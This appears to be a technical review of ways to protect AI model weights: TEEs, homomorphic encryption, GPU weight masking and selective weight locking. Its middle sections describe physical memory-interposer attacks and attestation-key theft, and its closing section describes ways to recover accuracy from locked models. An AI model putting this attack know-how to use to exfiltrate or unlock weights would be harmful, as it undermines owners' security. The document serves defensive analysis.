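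Wang, Shi and colleagues tested four models with 1.1 to 8 billion weights on an Orange Pi 5 Plus, a small development board with a Rockchip processor and 16 GB of memory. They compared TZ-LLM with an unprotected system that also loads its weights from storage for each request. With TZ-LLM, the first token arrived 5.2–28.3% later on average on sets of chat, summarising and app-control tasks. Text generation after that was 1.3–4.9% slower. The delay is much larger compared with an unprotected model that stays in memory, particularly for short prompts, where loading takes longer than computing. The board's processor design resembles a phone's, but the team did not test a commercial phone.

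The TrustZone-based design protects the weights from a user who has taken over the phone's main operating system, but not from someone who reads the memory chips directly, because TrustZone does not encrypt memory.

### Physical attacks on encrypted memory

Server TEEs encrypt their memory, but since 2025 researchers have broken that protection with cheap equipment. The attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between the processor and a memory module. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) puts the cost of the first two, WireTap and Battering RAM, at $50 to $1,000. Both target servers with DDR4 memory, the generation before the current DDR5.

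Battering RAM, an attack from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, uses an interposer board that costs less than €50. The board behaves normally while the server starts, so it passes the start-up checks (The Hacker News, 2025). The attacker then flips a switch, and the board redirects protected addresses to memory the attacker controls. This lets the attacker corrupt encrypted data or replay old data, and it defeats both Intel's SGX, which protects individual programs, and AMD's SEV-SNP, which protects virtual machines. The attack leaves no trace and needs only limited physical access to the motherboard, which a data centre's maintenance staff would have. According to KU Leuven, the weakness lies in the hardware design, so software cannot easily fix it.

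*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues) extended WireTap's approach to DDR5 servers for less than $1,000, using second-hand parts. The interposer only reads the encrypted traffic. These servers use deterministic encryption, so the same data written to the same memory address always produces the same ciphertext, and an attacker can recognise repeated values without decrypting them. The attacker also needs control of the operating system to put the target data on the memory module they are watching.

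Chuang and colleagues used this method to steal a signing key that Intel's attestations rely on. When the processor's software signs a statement, it prepares a table of numbers and looks up entries in an order that depends on a secret. The researchers recorded the encrypted form of each entry, watched which ones the software used, and worked out the secret from the sequence after observing a single signature. With the stolen key they could sign false statements for any machine, while Intel's system still listed the hacked server as fully trusted and up to date. They also presented an NVIDIA attestation from another computer as their own, which let them pass the checks while running GPU workloads with no TEE protection.

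For model weights, a forged attestation is more dangerous than a brief look at memory. An attacker can forge an attestation that claims they are running the approved software and includes their own temporary key. A broker that accepts it will encrypt the weight key for the attacker, who can decrypt the whole model on an ordinary computer. The Weight Custody Manifest does not solve this problem because, as Pogorelec notes, a valid signature looks the same whether the signing key is still in the chip or an attacker has it.

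Intel and AMD regard these attacks as outside the protection they promise. Intel says in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the new research does not change its position on physical attacks, and lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6 as affected. These include the types of processor that Chrapek and colleagues and Asad and Grunseid used in their test servers. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, updating the processor's built-in code cannot repair the memory encryption in current chips.

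Some services have responded by checking that a TEE is in a trusted data centre, or by accepting only specific processors. This can work well when a model owner rents machines from a large cloud company and trusts its staff. It helps much less against a customer who keeps the server in their own building, since that customer has all the access these attacks need. RAND recommends TEEs with protection against physical attacks for the most dangerous models, according to a summary by Pattern Labs and Anthropic. Intel and AMD explicitly exclude such attacks from the threats that the products concerned are meant to stop.

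### What a leak costs

If the master key or the readable weights leak, the gap between authorised and unauthorised accuracy falls to zero. In the invented example of the ten-class image model, a thief with only the encrypted file could reach 62% accuracy, the black-box reference, by querying the working model. With the key, the thief gets 91% without any training data or queries. The decrypted copy also gives the same answers as the original, including its mistakes.

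Separate keys for each tensor limit the damage only if the master key stays secret. A thief who obtains the key to one tensor of Qwen3-32B can read only that tensor, but one who obtains the master key can read all 707. Changing the master key after a leak protects new copies of the file but not copies a thief has already saved, because the old master key still unwraps the keys inside them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat the theft of an encrypted file as a security risk in its own right, because a thief can store it for years and wait for the key to leak or for someone to break the cipher.

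## Can a model run correctly without its weights being decrypted?

A leaked key or decrypted copy gives a thief the whole model, so some designs keep readable weights off the machine that does most of the computing. With homomorphic encryption, a computer works on encrypted numbers and produces an encrypted answer. With masking, a trusted execution environment (TEE) sends altered weights to an ordinary GPU and corrects the results. Both methods can give authorised users nearly the same answers as the original model. Homomorphic encryption is still extremely slow, taking more than a minute and a half to produce one token from a language model with 8 billion weights. Most systems that use it encrypt the user's prompt rather than the weights. Masking is much faster but usually has no comparable proof of security.

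### How CKKS computes on encrypted numbers

Three systems apply homomorphic encryption to neural networks. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation*, ran a language model with THEMIS. Yu, Soto and colleagues (2026), in *Cachemir*, made text generation faster for the same model. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *PrivDNN*, encrypted parts of small image classifiers. All three use CKKS, an encryption scheme that does approximate arithmetic on decimal numbers.

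CKKS first turns decimals into whole numbers by multiplying them by a large scale factor and rounding. It then packs many of them into one polynomial, m, so that a single operation acts on all of them at once. Cachemir packs 32,768 numbers this way. To encrypt m with the secret key s, the software picks a random polynomial a and a polynomial e with small random coefficients, called noise, and computes

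b = m + e − a·s

The encrypted message is the pair (a, b). Someone with the key s computes b + a·s and gets m + e, which is close to m. The noise e prevents an attacker who knows a few messages from finding s with ordinary algebra. The attacker instead has to solve a problem called Ring-LWE (ring learning with errors), which cryptographers believe is infeasible at the sizes these systems use.

Multiplication makes the error grow. For example, a scale factor of 1,000 turns 1.23 and 4.56 into 1,230 and 4,560. If noise changes these to 1,231 and 4,558, their product is 5,610,898. The product contains the scale factor twice, so the computer divides by 1,000 and gets 5,611, which stands for 5.611 instead of the exact answer, 5.6088. Real systems use far larger scale factors, about 2 trillion in Cachemir, so the error from one multiplication is tiny.

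Each such division also uses up some of the encrypted message's capacity for further multiplications. A fresh message in Cachemir allows 13 multiplications in a row before the server has to refresh it by bootstrapping, a slow procedure that adds another small error. In Yu and colleagues' GPU measurements, bootstrapping takes 1.78 of the 3.02 seconds needed for one of Llama-3-8B's 32 layers.

### Why softmax has to become a polynomial

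CKKS can add and multiply encrypted numbers and shift them along the packed list. These operations are enough to compute y = xW, but not the nonlinear steps between the multiplications. One of these steps is softmax, which sets how strongly each earlier token influences the current one. It turns a list of scores z₁, …, zₙ into positive fractions that add up to 1:

softmax(z)ᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ))

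This requires exponentials and a division. The usual solution is to replace both with polynomials, which need only additions and multiplications.

A polynomial approximation is accurate only within a limited range. For example, 1 + z + z²/2 is a reasonable substitute for exp(z) near z = 0. At z = −0.5 it gives 0.625, while the true value is about 0.607. At z = −5 it gives 8.5 instead of about 0.007. A polynomial with more terms can cover a wider range but needs more multiplications. Under a standard bound that Fan and colleagues cite, doubling the width of the range doubles the degree that guarantees a given accuracy.

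THEMIS therefore shrinks the scores before computing the exponentials. It divides them by 2 several times and afterwards reverses each halving with the identity

softmax(2z)ᵢ = softmax(z)ᵢ² / (softmax(z)₁² + … + softmax(z)ₙ²)

Halving the scores (2, 0) once gives (1, 0), whose softmax is (0.731, 0.269). Squaring these values gives 0.534 and 0.072, and dividing each square by their sum gives (0.881, 0.119), the softmax of (2, 0). The division needs its own polynomial, but its inputs lie in a narrower range. Most layers of Llama-3-8B need two of these rounds, and the last layer needs five.

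Large values elsewhere in the model cause the same difficulty, because a few outliers widen the range that a polynomial has to cover for every input. Fan and colleagues use an existing technique that spreads each outlier over many positions. Like Song and colleagues' rescaling, it changes the weights without changing the model's output.

Accurate polynomials add to the running time. Yu and colleagues compared the softmax approximations from three earlier systems on Llama-3-8B. MOAI's had typical errors greater than 1, which makes it useless for a quantity between 0 and 1. They adopted THOR's, which was much more accurate but needed 43 multiplications in a row instead of 20.

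### How the errors reach the answer

In THEMIS, encryption adds much less error to a single operation than the polynomial approximations may add. Under Fan and colleagues' settings, an operation at a typical bootstrapping step adds an error of about 0.0001. They allow the polynomials errors of up to 0.003 for softmax's exponentials, 0.01 for the steps that normalise each layer's inputs, and 0.02 for SiLU, a nonlinear function used after attention in each layer.

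Errors in each layer carry into the next and slightly change the final scores for possible next tokens. If the best token should score 9.1 and the runner-up 7.4, an error of 0.05 doesn't affect which one is chosen. If the scores are 9.12 and 9.10, the same error can change the choice, and all later tokens are then based on different text. Perplexity reflects these small shifts even when the chosen token stays the same.

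Fan and colleagues set error limits for their polynomials by adding random errors to an unencrypted copy of the model and increasing them until perplexity rose by 0.001. The finished polynomials raised perplexity by 0.119. Stricter polynomials, with errors of at most 0.00024, raised it by 0.122, so the loss must come from something other than the looser limits, perhaps inputs outside the ranges the polynomials cover.

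An unusual prompt could cause larger errors. Fan and colleagues measured the range of inputs to each nonlinear function on sample text and widened it by a factor of 1.2. Large values were similar in size in two collections of general text, WikiText-2 and C4, which suggests that the ranges suit ordinary prose. Computer code or a less common language might produce larger values, and outside its range a polynomial can be as inaccurate as the simple one above is at −5.

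### Whose secret is encrypted, and at what cost

| System and model | What is encrypted | Original → approximated or protected | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| THEMIS, Llama-3-8B | The user's prompt | Perplexity 12.67 → 12.79 | 366.4 seconds for a 128-token prompt on one H100 GPU |
| Cachemir, Llama-3-8B | The user's prompt | Perplexity 8.83 → 8.83; accuracy 71.32% → 71.57% on MRPC, a test of whether two sentences mean the same | 1.61 minutes per token on one A100 GPU |
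| PrivDNN, LeNet-5 | Some of the weights | Accuracy 99.36% → 99.22% on handwritten digits | 190 seconds for 5,000 images on a desktop computer |

The two perplexities for Llama-3-8B differ mainly because Yu and colleagues calculated perplexity per word, while Fan and colleagues used eight short samples containing 1,016 scored tokens.

In THEMIS and Cachemir, the user encrypts the prompt and the server multiplies it by unencrypted weights. Fan and colleagues treat the weights as public. Yu and colleagues want to hide them from the user, but do so only by keeping them on the server. The cloud company that runs the server can copy the weights, as can anyone who breaks into it. These systems help a patient keep medical details from a chatbot company, but they do not help a company that wants to install its model on a customer's machine.

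The table shows small accuracy losses, but none of the figures clearly comes from an encrypted run. Fan and colleagues got their perplexity of 12.79 by running the polynomials on unencrypted data. Their paper has a placeholder where the encrypted result should be, so the combined effect of encryption errors over 32 layers is unknown. They also ran one 128-token prompt under encryption three times and got the expected next token each time. Yu and colleagues compare the original model with what they call an "approximated" one. At 1.61 minutes per token, an encrypted run through the roughly 245,000 words of the WikiText-2 test set would take about nine months on one GPU, so they almost certainly tested the approximation without encryption. Their gain of 0.25 points on MRPC corresponds to one extra correct answer among the 408 sentence pairs of the usual validation set.

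Both systems are much faster than their predecessors. THEMIS processes a prompt 4.5 times as fast as an adapted version of THOR, largely because it prepares each readable weight for multiplication once and reuses the result. In one layer, this cut the preparation time from 30.33 to 1.07 seconds. THEMIS's total of 366.4 seconds does not include the time the user needs to encrypt the prompt. Like ordinary language models, Cachemir speeds up generation by keeping results for earlier tokens, in its case encrypted, instead of recomputing them.

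Even so, a 100-token answer from Cachemir would take about 2.7 hours. At the speed Zhu and colleagues measured on different hardware, the unencrypted Qwen3-32B, a model four times as large, would produce over 4,000 tokens in the time Cachemir needs for one. Yu and colleagues also estimated their figure by adding up separately timed parts. A complete run might be slower, because the prepared weights take up hundreds of gigabytes, far more than the GPU's 80 GB of memory.

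### Encrypting the weights as well

Encrypting both the weights and the user's data makes each multiplication harder. If the server multiplies two encrypted messages, (a₁, b₁) and (a₂, b₂), the result has to satisfy

(b₁ + a₁s)(b₂ + a₂s) = b₁b₂ + (a₁b₂ + a₂b₁)s + a₁a₂s²

The last term contains s², so the result no longer has the simple two-part form. The server has to convert it back using key switching, an operation Yu and colleagues describe as computationally demanding. THEMIS and Cachemir already need this for attention, where both factors depend on the prompt, but not for the much larger multiplications by weights. Encrypting the weights would also roughly double the hundreds of gigabytes of storage in Cachemir, because each packed group of numbers needs two polynomials when encrypted and only one when readable.

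The encrypted numbers in a calculation normally have to share one key. If the user holds that key, they can decrypt the weights, but if the model's owner holds it, the user can't read the answer without the owner's help.

Ren and colleagues choose the second arrangement. PrivDNN works on image classifiers built from filters, small tables of weights that each search an image for a pattern. It has four steps:

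1. The owner encrypts selected filters in the first layers and sends the whole model to the user.
2. The user runs images through both the encrypted and the readable filters. The images stay on the user's machine.
3. The user multiplies the encrypted results by a random number and sends them to the owner, who decrypts them and returns the disguised values.
4. The user divides by the random number and runs the remaining, readable layers.

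The owner therefore has to be online for every batch of images. This rules out offline use, but it lets the owner cut off a customer by refusing to decrypt.

PrivDNN drops some of the network's connections, because an unencrypted filter in the second layer cannot use the output of an encrypted filter in the first. Encrypting one of the six filters in LeNet-5's first layer and four of the sixteen in its second lowered accuracy on handwritten digits by 0.14 percentage points. With half the filters in the first two layers encrypted, accuracy rose from 90.22% to 90.78% for a larger network on CIFAR-10 and from 72.00% to 72.02% on Tiny-ImageNet, where the model is counted as correct if the right label is among its top five guesses. The gains are probably chance, since an accuracy of 90% on 5,000 test images has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points.

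These comparisons may understate what authorised users lose. The original models already use squaring in place of the usual nonlinear function wherever the calculation is encrypted, so the figures exclude any accuracy lost through that change. Ren and colleagues also probably measured the protected models' accuracy on unencrypted copies with the connections removed, since their program tried 22 choices of filter in 22 seconds in one search, while a single encrypted pass through the test images took 190 seconds.

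Encrypting all of LeNet-5 raised the time to process 5,000 images from 190 to 5,647 seconds. Memory is a bigger obstacle. The encrypted weights of one layer took up 151 GB. In the usual version of LeNet-5 that layer has 48,000 weights, so each needs about 3 MB instead of 4 bytes. Ren and colleagues reduce memory use to between 2.5 and 5 GB by encrypting only the filters whose removal does the most damage, but this leaves most of the model readable.

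A dishonest user could also send the owner's decryption service the encrypted weights instead of the results of a calculation, and the owner would return the decrypted weights. To prevent this, Ren and colleagues add a small extra layer. The owner keeps part of this layer secret and applies that part to everything before returning it. The extra layer lowered accuracy by at most 0.1%. They did not study more complex attacks by dishonest users.

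The security of CKKS depends on the Ring-LWE problem being hard to solve, and in November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum attack on some versions of that problem. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by outside cryptographers, Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers, and the quantum attack is far too slow to threaten current US encryption standards. The attack is therefore not a practical way to decrypt CKKS data today, although the group did not assess homomorphic encryption.

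### Sending altered weights to a GPU

Masking avoids most of this overhead. The GPU multiplies the input x by altered weights W′ instead of the real weights W, and the TEE converts the result y′ into the correct output y. The TEE can also compute softmax and the other nonlinear functions on unencrypted numbers, so it does not need to approximate them with polynomials.

The table below gives the formulas for a layer with n = 4,096 inputs and outputs, a typical size for a model with 8 billion weights. Π reorders the columns, and D multiplies each column by its own factor. S is a mask of mostly zeros. A is an n × r matrix and B is r × n, so their product AB is a full-sized mask built from far fewer numbers. R is a mask of independent random numbers.

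| Alteration | What the GPU receives | How the TEE corrects the result | Multiplications or divisions in the TEE per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | W′ = WΠ | y = y′Π⁻¹ | None |
| Scaling | W′ = WD | y = y′D⁻¹ | 4,096 |
| Sparse mask | W′ = W + S | y = y′ − xS | One for each nonzero number in S |
| Low-rank mask | W′ = W + AB | y = y′ − (xA)B | 65,536 if r = 8 |
| Full random mask | W′ = W + R | y = y′ − xR | 16.8 million |

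A low-rank mask takes little computation because the TEE first multiplies x by A, which gives only r numbers, and then multiplies those by B. It never has to build the full table AB during inference.

Wang, Dong and colleagues propose a scheme called ArrowCloak and list eight earlier ones, most of which reorder or scale the columns of a weight table. SOTER, for example, multiplies a whole table by one changing factor, and TransLinkGuard only reorders the columns. ArrowCloak combines reordering and scaling with a mask of rank 1.

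A two-by-two layer shows how the corrections fit together. Let W have rows (3, −1) and (0.5, 2), and let the input be (1, 2), so the correct output is (4, 3). Let A be the column (2, 1) and B the row (3, 4). Then AB has rows (6, 8) and (3, 4), and W + AB has rows (9, 7) and (3.5, 6). Multiplying the first column of W + AB by 10 and the second by 0.5, then swapping them, gives a table W′ with rows (3.5, 90) and (3, 35).

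1. The GPU multiplies (1, 2) by W′ and returns (9.5, 160).
2. The TEE swaps the two numbers to get (160, 9.5).
3. It divides them by 10 and 0.5 to get (16, 19).
4. It computes xA = 1 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 4, multiplies this by B to get (12, 16), and subtracts. The result is (4, 3).

A sparse mask is simpler. If the TEE adds 7 only to the top-right weight, the GPU returns (4, 10). The TEE then subtracts 1 × 7 from the second number to get (4, 3).

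The GPU should not receive the true inputs either. Someone who records enough true inputs and outputs of a layer can solve for its weights, and two pairs are usually enough for a two-by-two layer. Many systems therefore add a list of random numbers, m, to the input. With m = (5, −3), the GPU in the example receives (6, −1) and returns (18, 505). The TEE subtracts mW′ = (8.5, 345) to get (9.5, 160) and continues from step 2.

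Computing mW′ takes as much work as the multiplication the TEE is meant to avoid, so it has to be done in advance. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) compares several systems that mask the input in this way and describes an attack on those that rely on precomputed masks.

### When rounding destroys the answer

The formulas are exact in theory, but computers round numbers. The common 16-bit floating-point format keeps about three significant digits, and between 512 and 1,024 it can represent only multiples of 0.5. If the TEE adds a mask of 1,000 to a weight of 0.0123, the sum rounds to 1,000, and subtracting the mask gives 0 instead of 0.0123. In practice the TEE corrects the output rather than the weight, but the GPU has still computed that output from the rounded masked weight.

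A smaller mask causes less error. With a mask of 1, the same format returns 0.0127, an error of about 3%. The bfloat16 format, also 16 bits long and popular for language models, keeps fewer digits and returns 0.0156, an error of 27%. With 32-bit numbers, even a mask of 1,000 returns 0.01233, an error of 0.2%. Large masks generally hide small weights better, so the number format limits how well a mask can hide them without harming accuracy.

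A mask of any size can be added and removed without losing a digit if the weights are stored as whole numbers and the arithmetic wraps around at a fixed limit, like the hours on a clock. Suppose the software stores 0.0123 as 123 and numbers wrap around at 65,536. Adding a mask of 65,500 gives 65,623, which wraps around to 87. Subtracting 65,500 from 87 gives −65,413, which wraps around to 123. Converting the original weights to whole numbers may slightly reduce accuracy, however.

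Reordering columns causes no rounding. Multiplying by a power of two is also exact within the format's normal range, and rounding after multiplying by other numbers changes a 16-bit weight by at most about 0.05%. Additive masks need the most care. *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* (2026), which disguises the user's data rather than the weights, reports exact outputs in 32-bit arithmetic and close outputs at lower precision, with 20–30% more latency.

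### Accuracy and speed in practice

Published tests support the claim that masking is fast better than the claim that it leaves answers unchanged. Nayan, Zhang and Sun (2025), in *SecureInfer*, divided a reduced, four-layer version of LLaMA-2 between an Intel TEE and an ordinary GPU. They generated 50 tokens after a 300-token prompt in four ways:

| Where the model ran | Total time | Tokens per second |
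|---|---|---|
| GPU only | 2.87 seconds | 17.40 |
| SecureInfer | 5.92 seconds | 8.44 |
| Ordinary processor only | 22.39 seconds | 2.23 |
| TEE only | 27.68 seconds | 1.81 |

SecureInfer took 2.06 times as long as the GPU alone but was 4.7 times as fast as running everything in the TEE. Most of the TEE's slowness comes from not using a GPU, since an ordinary processor without a TEE was only slightly faster. The tested model had fewer layers than the full LLaMA-2 7B, which has 32, so these results do not show how quickly SecureInfer would run a model of normal size.

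It is also unclear how much of SecureInfer's running time comes from masking. According to its abstract, the GPU performs large multiplications on encrypted data. But a table in the paper lists the multiplications for attention and the feed-forward layers as running inside the TEE, with simpler steps on the GPU. If the table is right, the test mainly measures the overhead of dividing a model between two processors.

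As evidence of fidelity, Nayan and colleagues plot the distribution of the model's output scores in three of these set-ups. The curves nearly coincide, and the researchers attribute the small differences to rounding. However, two models can have the same overall distribution of scores and still score different tokens highest. Comparing the chosen tokens, or the perplexity, would be a better test. SecureInfer also changes its outputs slightly at random to make it harder to copy the model by querying it, which would affect authorised users too.

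*LoRO* (Xiong, Sun and colleagues) uses low-rank masks, so its results measure the effect of masking weights more directly. On average, inference took 1.49 times as long as without protection, compared with 112 times for a model running entirely in a TEE. The paper reports no accuracy loss, without retraining the model or changing its structure. Algebraically, masking should not reduce accuracy, provided the masks are small enough for the number format.

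Memory was the other obstacle for Xiong and colleagues. TEEs on small devices often have no more than 128 MB of protected memory, whereas separate full masks for a model with 7 billion weights would take up several gigabytes. A TEE that runs out of space has to keep moving data in and out, which is very slow. Xiong and colleagues therefore build the masks for all layers from a few shared factors, which need only tens of megabytes. However, this makes the masks of different layers related to one another, which could help an attacker.

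Running a model entirely in a TEE slowed it by a factor of 112 in Xiong and colleagues' tests but only 9.6 in Nayan and colleagues', probably in part because the four-layer model in the second set of tests needs much less memory. A masking scheme can therefore look far better or worse depending on what it is compared with. For example, ArrowCloak ran 2.83 times as fast as a model kept entirely in a TEE, but took about 46% longer than the same divided model without masks. The 46% figure is more useful to an owner who has already decided to use the GPU.

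## How much of a model must be hidden before it stops working?

Changing a few dozen well-chosen weights can reduce the accuracy of an image classifier with millions of weights to chance. Protecting the model requires hiding many more weights, because a thief can replace the changed values. If the thief knows which weights were changed and sets them to zero, the owner may have to hide 30% of one network, and more than 80% of another, before accuracy falls to chance. These figures matter for selective encryption schemes such as PrivDNN, which encrypt only some of the weights.

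### Random weights and important weights

A network can lose many random weights and still work because each output is the sum of many products, and losing some of them usually changes the total only slightly. In 2022, Rizomiliotis and colleagues set a random half of the weights in a small digit-reading network to zero. Accuracy fell from 99.0% to 81.8%, still far above the 10% that guessing would give.

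Owners look for the weights that matter most so they can do more damage with fewer changes. The simplest guide is a weight's magnitude. With an input of 1, zeroing a weight of 3 lowers the output by 3, while zeroing a weight of 0.01 lowers it by only 0.01. This test needs no data, but it doesn't show whether the output affects the final answer.

Gradients take the final answer into account. The gradient of a weight measures how quickly the loss, the error that training tries to reduce, rises as the weight increases. For small changes,

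change in loss ≈ gradient × change in weight

If a weight has a gradient of 4, raising it by 0.1 adds about 0.4 to the loss. With a gradient of 0.01, the same increase adds only 0.001. A weight close to zero can have a large gradient, in which case removing it does almost nothing but increasing it does a lot of harm. The owner can therefore use magnitude to choose which weights to remove, and gradients to choose which to alter and in which direction. Calculating gradients requires some labelled examples.

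Singular values, the third guide, rank patterns that run through a whole table of weights. LoREnc, described below, relies on them.

### Designs that alter a few weights

Cai, Chen and colleagues introduced sparse fast gradient encryption (SFGE) in the 2019 paper *Enabling Secure in-Memory Neural Network Computing by Sparse Fast Gradient Encryption* to protect chips whose memory keeps the weights after the power goes off. They first tried setting one whole channel of a network at a time to zero, which had little effect. SFGE instead adds up each weight's gradients over a set of test images, selects the weights with the largest totals, up to 20 per layer, and moves each by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss.

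SFGE changed about 2,000 of ResNet-101's roughly 45 million weights in steps of 0.1. This cut the model's accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, from 77.38% to 0.144%, where guessing would give 0.1%. The key needs to record only the position and direction of each change, which takes about 30 bits per changed weight, or less than 8 KB in total. Deeper versions of ResNet stopped working after fewer changes per layer, probably because errors grow as they pass from one layer to the next.

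Two years later, Xue, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *AdvParams*, made the changes one at a time. Their method works as follows:

1. The owner picks some layers at random and collects 300 labelled images.
2. The program calculates the gradient of every weight in one layer and selects the weight with the largest gradient, ignoring its sign.
3. It moves that weight by 7% of the layer's range of values, in the direction that raises the loss, but keeps it within the normal range.
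4. It recalculates the gradients and repeats, moving to another layer after a set number of steps, until the loss passes a threshold.

Recalculating the gradients accounts for the damage already done. On CIFAR-10, 47 changes to a ResNet with 850,864 weights cut accuracy from 92.02% to 10.86%. The accuracy of a DenseNet that recognises clothing fell from 91.01% to 10.36% after 23 changes in six layers, and to 10.75% when the program altered only the first layer. The choice of layer can matter a great deal. In an AlexNet that reads traffic signs, altering the first layer reduced accuracy from 94.85% to 12.64%, but altering any one of the other seven hardly reduced it.

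Also in 2021, Tian, Zhou and Duan, in *Probabilistic Selective Encryption of Convolutional Neural Networks for Hierarchical Services*, tested weights in groups. Their program gives each weight a probability of removal, removes random groups according to those probabilities, and adjusts the probabilities to minimise

performance after removal + λ × number of weights removed

The constant λ sets how strongly the program's selection is weighted towards small groups. The program encrypts the weights with the highest final probabilities. For VGG19 on CIFAR-10, encrypting 8% of the weights in four layers lowered accuracy from 91.24% to about 10%. The best simpler way of choosing weights needed 40%. In the usual version of VGG19, those four layers hold about 1.5 million of the 20 million convolutional weights, so the program encrypted about 0.6% of the convolutional weights.

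Tian and colleagues replace roughly 120,000 weights, compared with 47 for AdvParams. The difference is probably mostly due to how the two methods choose new values. AdvParams pushes each weight in a harmful direction, whereas Tian and colleagues use random-looking values drawn to match the rest of the layer.

*NNSplitter* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2023) reduces the size of the secret further by altering only weights that were already almost identical. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, these all lay within 0.00008 of −0.0012. A second, smaller network learns by trial and error which filters to target, and an optimiser then finds new values that reduce accuracy for the eligible weights in those filters. The trusted execution environment (TEE) stores the positions and a single original value, −0.0012, for all the altered weights. Restoring that value returned accuracy to 93.07%, the same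 as before.

Altering 275 of ResNet-18's 11.17 million weights to lock it reduced its accuracy to 10.00%. When the optimiser altered the same number of randomly chosen weights, accuracy fell only to 91.35%. Smaller networks were more fragile. In MobileNet-v2, which has 2.24 million weights, altering 835 random weights reduced accuracy from 93.91% to 78.18%, while altering the same number selected by NNSplitter reduced it to 10.48%.

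Duan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Active Protection Scheme of DNN Intellectual Property Rights*, disturb each layer in turn to find which affect accuracy most. They then select the largest weights in those layers, scramble their positions and shift their values. About 550 changes in three layers cut a ResNet-18's accuracy to 19.59%. In VGG-16, about 6,600 changes in three layers left accuracy at 43.95%, so a number of changes that nearly disables one network can leave another partly working.

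| Design | Model and data | Weights changed | Accuracy before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFGE, 2019 | ResNet-101, ImageNet | Up to 20 per layer | 77.38% → 0.144% |
| AdvParams, 2021 | ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 47 of 850,864 | 92.02% → 10.86% |
| Probabilistic selective encryption, 2021 | VGG19, CIFAR-10 | 8% of four layers | 91.24% → about 10% |
| NNSplitter, 2023 | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 275 of 11.17 million | 93.07% → 10.00% |
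| Duan and colleagues, 2025 | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | About 550 in three layers | Over 90% → 19.59% |

All five designs keep the new values within the layer's normal range, so a thief cannot find them by looking for unusually large numbers. This is essential because a thief who finds an altered weight can replace it.

### Filling in the missing weights

How far accuracy drops depends on the values the attacker chooses to replace the hidden weights. In one of Rizomiliotis and colleagues' tests, the owner hid a random 10% of the digit-reading network's weights. The network scored 11.0%, which is close to guessing, when the attacker replaced them with random numbers from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, but 98.1% when the attacker used zeros. Most trained weights are much smaller than 1, so the random numbers overwhelmed the calculation, while zeros were close to the correct values.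 The 11.0% score alone would have made the protection look excellent, although the visible weights still contained nearly everything the network had learned.

Rizomiliotis and colleagues repeated this test on the digit network and a larger one for CIFAR-10, hiding different shares of the weights. They chose which weights to hide either at random or in order of size, and always hid the biases (the constants that a layer adds to its outputs). The attacker knew which weights were missing but could not train replacements. The table shows the average accuracy when the attacker replaced the hidden values with zeros, which was usually the best or nearly the best of the four methods tested.

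| Share of weights hidden | CIFAR-10, random | CIFAR-10, largest | Digits, random | Digits, largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5% | 79.7% | 99.0% | 98.8% |
| Biases only | 57.9% | 38.0% | 98.9% | 98.6% |
| 10% | 43.3% | 32.2% | 98.1% | 85.2% |
| 20% | 28.2% | 18.2% | 95.4% | 87.7% |
| 30% | 10.4% | 10.3% | 93.6% | 77.2% |
| 50% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 81.8% | 43.2% |
| 70% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 38.1% | 25.7% |
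| 90% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 14.4% | 16.1% |

An attacker can make several attempts and keep the best one, so the best result matters as well as the average. With the largest 10% of the CIFAR-10 network's weights hidden, the best run of any method reached about 44% accuracy, compared with nearly 80% for the original. With more than 20% hidden, even the best runs did not do significantly better than guessing.

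Rizomiliotis and colleagues conclude that an owner can reveal 80% of the CIFAR-10 network's weights with practically no effect on security. That figure is slightly too high, because with exactly 20% hidden, the attacker still averaged 8 to 18 percentage points above guessing. Hiding 30% is enough, at least against an attacker who cannot do any training. The conclusion is wrong for the digit network, where an attacker with a random 80% of the weights gets 95.4% accuracy.

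The two CIFAR-10 columns cannot show whether hiding the largest weights works better than hiding random ones. With only the biases hidden, the two methods are identical, yet accuracy was 57.9% in one case and 38.0% in the other. The researchers trained a new network for each experiment, so this 20-point gap must come from differences between the networks. The digit networks start with almost equal accuracy, and hiding their largest weights clearly lowers it more than hiding random ones when 30% to 70% of the weights are hidden.

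Some small parts of a network, including the biases, are hard to replace by guesswork. Zhou, Luo and colleagues found something similar in VGG-11, where 5,504 numbers, only 0.02% of the model, rescale and shift the signals between layers. Resetting them to their neutral values of 1 and 0, the obvious guess, reduced accuracy from 92.39% to 13.77%.

### When the attacker has to find the weights first

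Ordinary encrypted weights are easy to locate, but NNSplitter, SFGE and AdvParams leave false weights among the real ones. NNSplitter's protection depends almost entirely on keeping the positions of the false weights secret. The original weights were so close to zero that an attacker who learned the 275 positions could set the weights there to zero and almost certainly recover most of the accuracy. Without the positions, an attacker can limit every weight to a narrower range to try to shrink the harmful ones. This raised the accuracy of the locked models, but never to 50%, because it eventually damaged the genuine weights too.

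An attacker can also repeat the owner's search. When Xue and colleagues ran the AdvParams selection on the locked models and reversed the changes it suggested, accuracy rose from 10.86% to 62.03% on CIFAR-10 and from 6.94% to 63.92% on traffic signs. They count this as evidence that the method is robust, but the attack regained more than 60% of the lost accuracy without retraining the model. The attack probably works because many altered weights still have large gradients.

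SFGE appears harder to reverse in this way. When Cai and colleagues recalculated the gradients of the locked ResNet-101, the 1,000 highest-ranked weights in each layer included on average only 14.3% of the altered ones, compared with 40.8% in VGG-16. They did not report how much accuracy an attacker could regain by using these rankings. Tian and colleagues tested attacks that smooth out irregular weights without knowing their positions, and the best one raised VGG19's accuracy from 10% to 24.72%.

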